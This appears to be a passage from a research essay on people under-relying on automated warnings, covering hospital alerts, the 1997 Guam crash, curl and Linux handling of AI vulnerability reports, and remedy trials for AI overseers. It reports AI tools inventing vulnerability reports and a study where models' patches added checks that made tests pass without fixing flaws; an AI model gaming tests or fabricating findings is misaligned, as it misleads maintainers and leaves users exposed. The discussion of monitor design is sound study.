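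Updating a scanner doesn't necessarily restore developers' confidence in it. Wadhams and colleagues cite research in which a new version gave very different results from the old one, which developers could take as a sign of improvement or as another reason to doubt the tool. Their review also cites evidence that scanner warnings led developers to fix many vulnerabilities they had overlooked.

### Ignored alerts in hospitals

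Hospital software interrupts doctors and nurses with warnings about drug interactions, allergies and unfinished tasks. Many of these alerts follow fixed rules and do not involve AI, but they show how professionals respond to frequent warnings. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research by Phansalkar and colleagues in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%, and warns that overriding can become a habit that causes clinicians to miss important alerts.

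A high override rate does not prove under-reliance, because most of the alerts may be unimportant. At one large medical centre, clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. A doctor could have overridden that 92% without missing anything important, but a doctor who overrode 87% at random would have dismissed, on average, more than three of the roughly four useful alerts per admission. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts, and clinicians became more willing to accept the alerts.

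Some alerts are wrong because they are badly designed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* gives the example of a suicide-risk alert that appears because a patient's records list depression, even if the patient is in hospital for another reason. Another alert, meant for doctors admitting a patient, also interrupts outpatient staff who only open the record. Staff who override these alerts are responding sensibly, and training them to trust the system more would not help.

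Devices that monitor patients' vital signs cause similar problems. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts. Of these, 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 reported positive effects and 4 reported mixed effects. Frequent false alarms led staff to ignore alerts, including some that could have meant a patient was getting worse. Staff sometimes deliberately switched alarms off.

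None of these figures gives the share of ignored alerts that were real. The figure from the large security operation mentioned earlier does not give it either, because it covers all alerts, not just those that analysts ignored. Finding that share requires investigating a sample of dismissed alerts or following every case until the outcome is known, as the British screening study did.

### The 1997 Guam air crash

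Switching off a noisy alarm removes its correct warnings as well as its false ones. On August 6, 1997, Korean Air flight 801 hit high ground about three miles from Guam's airport during a night approach. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) equipped Guam's radar with a system that warns air traffic controllers when a plane is too low. According to the FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, an account of a plane crash there, the system originally covered everything within 54 nautical miles of the radar antenna. It produced so many nuisance alerts that the FAA restricted it to a one-mile band between 54 and 55 miles away. The plane crashed well inside the area the system no longer covered. Investigators concluded that the full system would have given controllers 64 seconds' warning, enough time to alert the crew.

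The restriction did more damage than ignoring alerts one by one, because a controller who has dismissed many false alerts can still respond to the next one if the system produces it.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) mainly blamed the crash on the captain, who did not properly brief and fly the approach, and on the other two crew members, who did not check what he did. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2000) lists the FAA's "intentional inhibition" of the warning system as a contributing factor, along with the FAA's poor management of the system, the captain's fatigue and inadequate training.

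Controllers might also have missed the 64-second warning. Another radar display had a working low-altitude alert that used a different method. It began about six seconds before impact, but the controller responsible was not monitoring the flight. He told investigators that he had been busy with other duties, although transcripts show no activity in the 21 seconds before the crash. In the cockpit, an automated alert warned that the plane was descending too fast, and the first officer said the rate was acceptable. Seconds later he called for the crew to abandon the landing, but the plane hit the hill before it could climb away.

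## Case reports from software security

Hospitals and airports choose the systems that warn their staff, but the maintainers who decide what goes into widely used software also get warnings from strangers. Some of these strangers are experienced security researchers, and others paste in AI output without checking it. From 2024, some projects received so many reports of nonexistent flaws written by AI that their maintainers had good reason to distrust all AI-generated reports. The reports then improved, so these projects give some idea of whether distrust continues after reports become more reliable.

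### How maintainers handle a vulnerability report

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described how the project handled reports in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). An outsider writes privately to the project about a suspected flaw, and one of seven maintainers usually replies within an hour. The team then works out whether the problem is real, which can take anything from hours to several days. It quickly dismisses most reports. Some of the others describe ordinary bugs, which the team moves to its public bug list. The few real vulnerabilities, meaning bugs that an attacker could exploit, get a severity grade, a fix and a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue.

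Wrongly dismissing a report leaves the flaw in place for an attacker to find. Mistaking a vulnerability for an ordinary bug does less harm, because the team will probably fix it anyway. But users get no security warning and may be slow to update. Maintainers also copy security fixes into curl's long-term-support versions, so a fix not labeled as one may be left out.

If a project refuses to give a real vulnerability a CVE number, the reporter can appeal and someone else can assign one, as Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). But this only helps if the reporter persists.

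### Invented reports at curl

Stenberg first complained publicly about AI reports in January 2024, in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*. In the same post he accepted that people might one day use AI to find real flaws, but he had seen no good examples. His later slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), examine a report in which the supposedly faulty function, the crash and the debugging session were all made up.

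In May 2025, curl's maintainer lost patience after receiving another report about a function that curl does not have. According to heise's *cURL maintainer*, he began asking everyone who submitted a report whether they had used AI, and said he would immediately ban anyone who sent what the team considered AI rubbish. He said the project had not yet received a valid security report made with AI.

That record justified a lot of suspicion, but it may have made AI-assisted reports look slightly worse than they were. Maintainers recognised such reports partly by their mistakes, so they might not have noticed when someone used AI carefully and sent an accurate report in their own words.

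*Death by a thousand slops* (2025) reports that only about 5% of that year's submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities by early July. Stenberg, who calls worthless reports "slop", estimated that about 20% of submissions were AI slop, so AI did not obviously account for most of the failures. He also saw more bad reports that looked human-written, though he suspected that AI had helped with many of them.

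The first accurate AI report arrived a month later, on August 11, 2025, from a Google team called Big Sleep, which had used an AI agent to find a vulnerability. In September the researcher Joshua Rogers sent over two hundred possible problems, most of which he had found with an AI code analyser called ZeroPath. Stenberg could have justified ignoring the list, but he and a colleague worked through it in a couple of days and made about 50 fixes, as he recounts in *A new breed of analyzers* (2025). Few of the findings were completely false, and he publicly praised their quality.

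More lists followed from Rogers and the security company Aisle. According to the October 17, 2025 issue of Stenberg's weekly letter, *Daniel's week*, the team had checked 809 findings and fixed about 15% of them. Most of these were ordinary bugs, so the 15% cannot be compared with the 5% of reports that were genuine vulnerabilities.

While maintainers were accepting these findings, other people kept submitting invented reports. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced that curl would stop paying for vulnerability reports at the end of January. By then, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to a news report quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Ending the rewards removed a reason to submit a report on the off chance that it was right. It was not a judgement that all AI findings were worthless, and people could still report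 flaws without payment.

### Better reports, and many more of them

curl also left HackerOne, the website through which it had received reports, and returned in March 2026. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), published that April, Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem. Almost every report now involved AI, and most were very good. The share that the team confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15–16%, at or slightly above its level in 2024. By May, according to *The pressure* (2026), reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate.

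| Period | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Confirmed vulnerabilities, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 1.5 a week (calculated) | About 15% | About 1 a month |
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% | About 1 every ten weeks |
| Spring 2026 | More than 1 a day | 15–16% | About 1 a week |

A maintainer who ignored every report would have missed about three vulnerabilities in the first half of 2025. By the following spring, they would have missed that many in three weeks.

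Better tools are probably the main reason curl started getting better reports. When someone asked what the project had done, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied that it had done nothing differently and that the tools had changed. The project had in fact just stopped paying for reports, which probably discouraged some of the worst ones, but maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend.

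Better reports can take longer to check. A maintainer can dismiss a report about a nonexistent function by searching the code, but must investigate an accurate report about an unlikely sequence of events. According to Stenberg's slides, each report takes hours to days of work, and the better ones take more. Reading six or seven reports to find one vulnerability in 2026 may therefore have taken as long as reading twenty in 2025.

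### The argument against ignoring AI reports

Stenberg still meets people who tell him to ignore anything made with AI, and he answered them in October 2026 in *ignore the slop*. He argued that AI-assisted reports point out real problems, and that ignoring a real vulnerability because of how someone found it leaves users exposed. Curl's reputation depends on fixing such flaws, and some of its developers sell support contracts that include secure releases. He added that invented reports had almost disappeared since the spring, although many users still believed that curl was suffering from them.

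On September 15, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw in curl that could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading a file to it. In *A UAF turned RCE* (2026), Stenberg called it one of curl's worst in a long time. Tong had used Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which Stenberg presumed relied on the company's AI models. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

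According to The Hacker News' *curl Patches HTTP/2 Upload Flaw After PoC Demonstrates Client-Side Code Execution* (2026), every version of curl since February 2025 had contained the flaw, and it was the first that curl had rated "high" since October 2023. If the maintainers had discarded the report, the flaw would have remained until someone else found it. It is unclear how much harm that would have done. The attack required an upload of roughly the right size and detailed knowledge of the victim's software, so a crash was much more likely than a takeover, and no attacks had been reported.

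### When a correct finding is not a vulnerability

The same scanner then reported 45 supposed vulnerabilities to curl in a single email on November 5. Maintainers assessed them all within two weeks, and Stenberg published the verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026).

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

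The scanner's precision was 11% counting only vulnerabilities and 91% counting all real faults. The completely wrong finding had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it reported. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but labelled bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. He thought the project might reconsider taking part if the faults in later batches were as trivial.

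The line between a bug and a vulnerability is partly a matter of judgement. According to *Daniel's week* of April 18, 2026, Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability and decided the same afternoon that it was just a bug. The project has also raised its standard. AI systems often find strange combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use, and Stenberg wrote in October that he intended to decline more such reports. A lower confirmation rate in late 2026 could therefore reflect stricter maintainers as much as worse reports.

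A stricter standard saves time but makes it easier to reject an important vulnerability. As a safeguard, curl has required people to submit minor vulnerabilities publicly since October 26, and the policy in *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026) lets anyone challenge a verdict with a convincing argument. The main purpose was to share the work, because maintainers were close to exhaustion. According to *Daniel's week* of October 24, 2026, about ten reports a day had arrived over the previous week.

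In early December the scanner sent another 25 findings, all rated low. Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* of December 5, 2026 that the team had put them off until after its next release, for which it already had 19 confirmed vulnerabilities to publish. The maintainers had only decided to do more urgent work first, but a log might show the 25 findings as flags that nobody acted on.

### Linux, from false reports to duplicates

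The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. In a post apparently from July 2025, Greg Kroah-Hartman (gregkh), one of its senior maintainers, mocked reports from AI tools. He said that several a week were turning out to be false because the tools could not read the C programming language properly, and asked why anyone would expect a language model to do better than a compiler.

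A later post, apparently from November, was milder. Invented reports were down to about one a week, and gregkh acknowledged that someone had recently used an AI tool to find a security bug, checked that it was real, and supplied a fix.

In March 2026 he told the journalist Steven J. Vaughan-Nichols that the situation had changed about a month earlier, and that open-source projects were now getting good AI-assisted reports that described real problems. He said the earlier reports had not really worried the kernel team because they were so obviously wrong.

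By May the complaint was that too many people were sending the same correct reports. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. Researchers were running the same tools on the same code, and nobody outside the list could see what others had reported. Willy Tarreau, another maintainer, had said in March that the list received five to ten reports a day, most of them sound, compared with two or three a week two years earlier.

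Duplicate reports make rejection rates hard to interpret. If ten people report the same flaw, maintainers may fix it once and reject nine correct reports. Those rejections are not under-reliance on AI, because the flaw has been fixed. If a maintainer wrongly rejects the first report, a clearer duplicate may arrive the next day and correct the mistake, but a busy maintainer might also dismiss it as a repeat of the rejected one.

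The kernel's new rules treat AI-found bugs as public, on the reasoning that if one researcher's tool can find a bug, so can other people's. Reporters must write briefly, send the bug to the developers responsible for that code and include a verified way to reproduce it. Torvalds also wanted them to write a fix. By then Kroah-Hartman was doing this himself, with an AI bug-finding machine he called the Clanker T1000.

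### Apple's cap on open reports

Apple limited how many reports each researcher could have open at once, and the limit held up a genuine one. TechSpot and The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported* both draw on reporting by the Financial Times.

Apple confirmed to the newspaper that it had introduced the cap in response to a flood of AI-generated claims and had since contacted Bynario, a small Italian security company. A researcher who reaches the cap has to wait 30 days before filing again but can ask for a higher limit at any time.

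The rest comes mainly from Bynario. In 2026 its seven employees used ChatGPT to find more than 50 exploits in three weeks, after reporting eight to Apple the year before. When they tried to report five of the new ones, the cap blocked them. One of the flaws could give an attacker full control of a Mac, and Bynario's chief executive, Alfredo Pesoli, estimated that it would sell for $100,000 to $200,000 on the black market. Neither account mentions anyone exploiting the flaw while the report was waiting.

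The cap kept these reports from reaching Apple's reviewers, so nobody there misjudged them, and more trust in AI would have made no difference. A cap also most affects people who suddenly have many findings, real or invented. Automatically raising the limit for researchers with a good record would better separate real findings from invented ones, and Bynario presumably had such a record after eight reports.

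curl went further than Apple and refused every vulnerability report for the whole of July 2026 to give its maintainers a rest. Stenberg ignored the one report that reached him by email, he wrote in *What the bliss taught us* (2026). He called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Maintainers recovered, reviewed neglected contributions and saw no emergency, though he admitted that he could not yet tell whether attackers had gained from it. The serious flaw that Anthropic reported in September was in the code throughout that month. Anyone who had found it in July would have met a notice asking them to come back in August.

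### Sorting reports as the bottleneck

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that refusing reports has become much easier to defend. Maintainers used to owe researchers a prompt answer because researchers offered two scarce things, knowledge of a flaw that others had missed and secrecy until a fix was ready. Now, he says, maintainers and attackers can both run AI systems that are as good as almost any researcher. The bottleneck is working out which findings are real, and researchers can't help much with that unless the maintainers already trust them. Sorting through reports is therefore about as productive as sorting through an AI system's output directly.

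In his slides, Stenberg quotes figures from the company Contrast Security that show how much more it can cost to check AI findings than to produce them. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or about 9 cents each. Having engineers assess them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding. If one finding in ten were real, checking would cost $360 per real flaw, which is cheap if the flaw could expose customers' data but expensive if nobody will ever trigger it.

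Valsorda's argument is strongest if different AI systems find the same flaws. The duplicates at Linux suggest that they often do, but curl's experience in August 2026 is evidence against it. On August 24, Stenberg wrote that Anthropic's Mythos model could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that Aisle's system found six vulnerabilities within days of that post. Fort works for Aisle and has an interest in the comparison. But three weeks after Stenberg's post, Anthropic's scanner also found the high-severity flaw among them, which had been in curl for a year and a half.

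A maintainer who refuses outside AI-generated reports because her own AI scan found nothing may therefore be relying too much on her scan and too little on the reports.

Valsorda seems uneasy about the conclusion. Days before writing the post, he had argued that curl's planned break went too far, because ignoring a security report felt wrong. He then found he had no argument that handling such reports was the best way to protect users.

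### Fabricated entries and faulty fixes

By the summer of 2026, curl had stopped receiving invented reports, but they still appeared elsewhere. The security company JFrog examined 55 CVE entries from a single source on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that 54 were AI-generated fakes. The fakes had nonetheless reached the US government's official vulnerability database, as Constantin (2026) reports in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*. Some described critical flaws in SQLite, a widely used database program, and one had the maximum severity score of 10.

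One bad source shows what can happen when nobody tests a report before passing it on, though it is weak evidence of how many entries in the whole database are false. Companies use these entries to decide what to repair, so staff could spend days on a flaw that doesn't exist, or hand it to an AI agent that tries to fix it. At curl or Linux, a maintainer who knows the code would probably have stopped the same report. Invented reports also mean that accepting real ones takes more work, since a CVE number no longer guarantees that anyone has checked the report.

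AI-written fixes are another reason for caution. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious vulnerabilities disclosed between March and May 2026, including flaws in Chrome and the Linux kernel. They varied how the models worked and the information they gave them, which was sometimes incomplete or incorrect. They counted a fix as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing anything else the program did.

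Both models had a low success rate. They often closed only some of the routes, or added a check that made the tests pass without fixing the underlying fault. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to change how a program behaves, hide a vulnerability or create a new one than to fix the original.

The test was deliberately hard, with every vulnerability needing a complicated repair. Routine bugs should be easier to fix. The models themselves graded the results, and people reviewed disagreements. At curl, a few of the fixes suggested by Anthropic's scanner were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work out the repair herself.

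An AI system can be good at finding faults but poor at repairing them, so a maintainer who learns to trust its reports shouldn't extend that trust to its fixes. A bad fix can be worse than a wrongly rejected report, because people assume the problem is gone once a fix is in place, while someone may report a rejected flaw again.

### How quickly people changed their minds

Stenberg went from saying he had never seen a valid AI-assisted report to praising a long list of AI findings in about four months. Kroah-Hartman went from mocking the reports to calling them good in roughly eight months. Both men's early experience with AI reports was much worse than what participants encountered in the laboratory experiments on early errors, but neither man's distrust lasted once the reports improved.

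They had advantages that many reviewers lack. A maintainer can usually find out within days whether a report is true, whereas an auditor may wait years. Good reports also increasingly came with code that triggered the fault, which made them harder to dismiss by mistake. Neither man treated all AI as the same. Stenberg was banning people for invented reports in the same year that he worked through Rogers's findings, and he wrote that "one AI is not necessarily like the other AI".

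The developers who described noisy review bots inside a large company could stop reading the bots' comments, but the curl and Linux maintainers kept reading security reports, partly because missing a real vulnerability would have been very damaging.

Public opinion seems to have changed more slowly, though the evidence is thin. About half a year after Stenberg declared the flood of invented reports over, he said many users still believed it was happening, but he did not cite a survey. Some people who urge him to ignore AI reports object to AI on ethical grounds, so better reports might not change their minds. News coverage may also help the old impression persist. TechSpot's article on Apple, published after curl's recovery, illustrated the problem with curl's low confirmation rate from 2025, though it also noted that good reports had increased.

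Rules can lag too, because a cap stays in place until someone changes it, even if the reports improve. Apple's cap blocked Bynario at a time when AI was producing both more false reports and more real ones. But organisations can change their rules quickly. Linux adopted its policy on AI-found bugs within about three months of the change Kroah-Hartman noticed, and curl changed its procedures several times in 2026.

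Stenberg and Kroah-Hartman are also unusual in that they write publicly about their work and lead projects that attract the best researchers and tools. A maintainer who stopped reading AI reports for good in 2025 would be unlikely to announce it, so the published cases probably overstate how readily people reconsider.

The cases also don't show how many true reports maintainers rejected. The confirmation rates count what the team accepted, so a mistaken decision changes the rate but isn't otherwise recorded. The figures exclude reports that a ban, a cap or a month's closure kept out.

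Researchers could estimate how many valid reports curl has rejected, because the project publishes its closed HackerOne reports, including the rejected ones. They could give a sample to independent experts without revealing the original verdicts, or check whether any rejected report described a flaw that the team later confirmed when someone else reported it.

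## Trials of remedies and the use of AI as an overseer

The maintainers of curl and Linux accepted more AI reports once the reports got better. If an AI system is already good but staff still reject its output, their employer needs a different remedy, and researchers have tried many. Most make people more willing to follow the AI, so people accept more of its output, both correct and wrong. Such a remedy is worth using only if the mistakes it helps people correct outweigh the AI errors it leads them to accept.

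In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who trusted the system more switched to correct advice more often, but also gave up their own correct judgements more often when the advice was wrong. The two relationships were about equally strong. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in an art task, where people who did better when the AI misled them tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42).

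Some professionals reject correct advice much more often than they accept wrong advice. In a dermatology task in the same paper, participants who were wrong at first switched to correct advice only 10% of the time on average, while those who were right at first resisted wrong advice 85% of the time. This group missed many corrections that a remedy making them more receptive to advice could have addressed.

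### Letting people adjust the output

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) tested whether people accept an imperfect model more readily if they can change its forecasts. In the first experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test. They knew a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Three of the four groups chose beforehand whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay.

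When people had to take the model's forecasts unchanged, only 32% chose the model. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did. People who could move every forecast did so by 4.7 percentiles on average, less than half of what was allowed. The groups that could make changes were more accurate and earned larger bonuses. In a later experiment, the amount by which people could change the forecasts did not affect how many chose the model.

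The experiment did not measure over-reliance separately, and following this model more closely usually gave better results. In another of the experiments, people who could adjust the forecasts also stayed confident in the model after it made mistakes. Such confidence is useful while the model is good but becomes harmful if the model gets worse.

The equivalent for flags would be to let a reviewer lower a flag's severity or correct its location, rather than having to accept or dismiss the whole flag. Curl's maintainers did something like this when they reclassified 36 of 45 supposed vulnerabilities as ordinary bugs. But Dietvorst and colleagues tested adjustments to numbers, so applying their result to flags is an extrapolation.

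### The average effect of 32 experiments

*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 effects from 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion. The average remedy had an effect of 0.23 standard deviations. If one person who received a remedy and one who didn't were picked at random, the first would be more receptive to the algorithm about 56% of the time. Changes to the setting in which people use the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 65% in the same comparison.

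Capogrosso and colleagues recommend further tests of telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and of framing the task as more objective. Neither approach helps a user judge whether a particular piece of advice is right. Both could make people more receptive to a poor algorithm, so a gain of 0.55 in receptiveness is not necessarily a gain in appropriate reliance. The exercise in which auditors wrote about their professional strengths has the same weakness, because all the advice in that trial was good.

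### Explanations timed to the user's trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) varied the AI's behaviour according to how much the user trusted it. Each participant worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI assistant. Lay people answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed invented patients. After every problem, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

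Doctors rejected 68% of the correct diagnoses that differed from their own when their trust was low, compared with 40% at other times. They accepted 26% of the wrong ones when their trust was high, compared with 8% at other times.

In the main trials, the assistant added a short argument for its answer when the trust rating was 4 or lower, and reasons why its answer might be wrong when the rating was above 8. The table compares these moments with similar moments for people whose assistant never changed its behaviour. The ranges cover one group of doctors and two groups of lay people.

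| | Argument for the answer, when trust was low | Reasons for doubt, when trust was high |
|---|---|---|
| Error the remedy targeted | Under-reliance fell 13–31% | Over-reliance fell 10–23% |
| Both error rates added together | Fell 9–38% | Fell 19–36% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | Rose 10–19% | Rose 8–20% |

Combining the two remedies gave the best results overall, and neither remedy simply exchanged one error for the other. Doctors' accuracy fell when they saw the supporting argument on every case. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always see explanations read many misleading ones and stop trusting explanations.

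Delays worked in only one direction. A forced ten-second pause before the final decision reduced over-reliance when trust was high. When trust was low, a ten-second message claiming that the AI was thinking did not reduce under-reliance. (The AI was not in fact doing any extra reasoning.)

These are the most encouraging results on under-reliance, but the conditions were favourable. Participants learned after every case whether the AI had been right, which auditors and security reviewers rarely do. The assistant also needed people to report their trust, because the researchers could not infer it accurately from behaviour. Each group had only 20 doctors.

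The doctors also had less reason to follow the AI than the 68% suggests. They were right 74% of the time on their own, and the AI was right about 71%. If the doctors' errors were independent of the AI's, a doctor who disagreed with the AI and knew nothing else would have done slightly better to keep her own diagnosis. She could have done better still by using the AI's stated confidence, which matched its real accuracy.

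### Advice that the AI sometimes withholds

An AI system can also withhold advice when it has little to add. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects people's response to the advice they do receive. The analysis covered 455 people, who each made eight personal-finance decisions and never learned whether they or the AI had been right. One group received advice on every decision. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, but the AI withheld advice on two decisions picked at random. The researchers measured acceptance on the last two decisions, when both groups received advice.

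Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, silence on earlier decisions raised acceptance from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the other 340, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, which could be due to chance. Weighted by group size, the two changes almost cancel out. Wolczynski and colleagues think that self-rated experts find it tiring to keep weighing advice against their own opinion, and that silence gives them a rest.

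All the advice was correct, so the trial can't show whether the confident group would also have accepted more bad advice. Accepting the advice didn't always improve the answer, because each problem had two good answers and the AI sometimes recommended switching from one to the other. The comparison group's AI made such recommendations while the selective AI stayed silent. Some of the difference may therefore reflect annoyance at pointless advice rather than a liking for silence.

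### Warnings, friction and fuller displays

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered law-school logic questions and estimated quantities from images, first alone and then with advice from a language model. The advice came with a disclaimer, with its uncertain parts highlighted, or in a form that implied the answer without stating it. These remedies reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting the advice.

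*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on whether people notice false AI answers and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of the experiments it reviewed, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnoses. *Interacting with fallible AI* tried to make people distrust an AI system that misclassified images, but their decisions did not improve.

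Precise warnings may work better than general ones. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people who read how often the AI was wrong followed fewer of its wrong suggestions and made fewer mistakes in the task. A general warning had a similar effect in one experiment, but in another it did not stop people from following wrong suggestions while the AI was advising them.

Making people ask for an AI's advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 80 people decided whether pairs of photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. Participants saw the AI's verdict automatically on half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it on the others, which they did about a quarter of the time. Having to ask did not change their overall accuracy, but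 they were slightly less accurate on pairs the AI had judged correctly and seemed to do slightly better on pairs it had judged wrongly.

Less directive advice can also lead people toward both good and poor choices. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an AI system gave clinicians a list of treatment plans to consider instead of a single recommendation. The share of clinicians who chose one of the plans rose from 29.7% to 57.2% when the plans were good and from 1.8% to 17.8% when they were poor. The two increases did not differ significantly.

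Showing people how the AI reached its verdict has a similar drawback. The AI system in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* judged used-car prices from photographs and from technical specifications, then combined the two judgments. Some of the 240 participants saw both partial verdicts. When the partial verdicts agreed, participants who saw them followed the AI more than those who didn't, although the AI was right 75% of the time whether they agreed or not. When the partial verdicts disagreed, seeing them made no difference. People could also be more willing to accept an AI overseer's verdict when it reports that several of its checks agree, even if that agreement is little evidence that the verdict is right.

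### Helping people judge the advice

Remedies that give people relevant knowledge look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Cabrera and others in which descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students who had attended a workshop on AI judged the correctness of AI answers more accurately than those who had not. An employer could tell reviewers, for example, that an AI overseer is reliable on leaked passwords but poor at judging unusual contracts.

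Higher stakes may help as well. When participants in *Raising the Stakes* had more money to lose, they used AI advice more appropriately and were better at discounting wrong advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), paying people for accuracy made them more likely to override the AI and answer correctly, but they were still less willing to say they didn't know than people who got no advice.

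*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the problem alone. It also cites a study of 373 people in which three kinds of friction did not reduce the AI's influence on judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

An employer can also avoid giving advice at all. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses a scheme in which a person and an AI system judge each item separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. If people are right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, then

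accuracy with a tie-breaker = ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah

The three terms cover the items on which both are right, only the first person is right, and only the AI is right. When one person decides after seeing the AI's advice, the formula becomes

accuracy with advice = ha + h(1 − a)k + (1 − h)as

where k is how often she keeps a correct answer against wrong advice and s is how often she switches to correct advice.

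If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the tie-breaker scheme is right 83% of the time. With the rates from the hotel-review experiment (k = 72%, s = 30%), a person with advice is right only 73% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone. The drawback of the scheme is that a second person has to judge 38% of the items, and has to judge them on their merits. Arbitrating pairs in the British screening study overruled correct AI flags, so it would be safer if the second person did not know which verdict came from the AI. This precaution is based on reasoning rather than a trial.

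### Six choices for an AI overseer

None of these trials involved staff at an AI developer responding to flags from an AI monitor. To show how often its staff under-rely on a monitor, a developer would have to publish how many flags they dismissed, how many of those flags someone re-examined, and how many of the re-examined flags pointed to real problems.

Meanwhile, the case for each design choice combines evidence from other work with reasoning.

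| Design choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Launch only when precision is high | Tested with other alarms and alerts |
| Re-test staff's beliefs when the model changes | Partly tested: stating a system's accuracy changes reliance. Doing so at each update is reasoned |
| Require a reason for each dismissal | Reasoned |
| Re-examine a random sample of dismissed flags | Used in research to find missed problems. The effect on staff is reasoned |
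| Insert known true cases | Reasoned, with a related scheme tested on simulated workers |
| Let some flags trigger a reversible pause | Reasoned |

Of the remedies, high precision at launch has the best support. People in Manzey and colleagues' experiments ignored many alarms when precision was low, and clinicians accepted more alerts after a hospital cut the number of alerts by 75%. Some experiments also suggest that early errors can reduce reliance for a while. A developer can measure precision before launch by running the overseer silently and having experts check its flags.

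A system that flags fewer items to raise precision also misses more of the items it should catch. In the 10,000-item example, showing only the 185 high-scoring flags would raise precision from 15% to 32% but hide 30 of the 90 correct flags. Where a miss is extremely harmful, waiting for high precision would do more harm than good.

Warnings also need to be specific. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), users judged AI-generated warnings about their chatbot conversations. They valued warnings that identified a particular problem and matched the seriousness of the possible error. Thirteen participants complained that warnings were false, irrelevant, overcautious or inconsistent, and 13 complained that they were too frequent, repetitive or distracting. One participant wanted the tool to highlight the false part of an answer.

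Re-testing reviewers' beliefs about an AI's accuracy guards against both too much and too little trust. Before using a new version, reviewers could estimate its precision, judge 20 or so past flags whose outcomes are known, and then see the measured figure. Without this, distrust may persist after the AI improves. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, trust fell when the AI's advice got worse and did not return to its original level when the advice improved. Stating an AI's accuracy can change behaviour even when the stated figure is wrong. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people followed an AI more when they read that it was highly accurate, although its real accuracy had not changed. The figure should therefore be measured on the employer's own items, and reviewers should get a new one whenever precision rises or falls.

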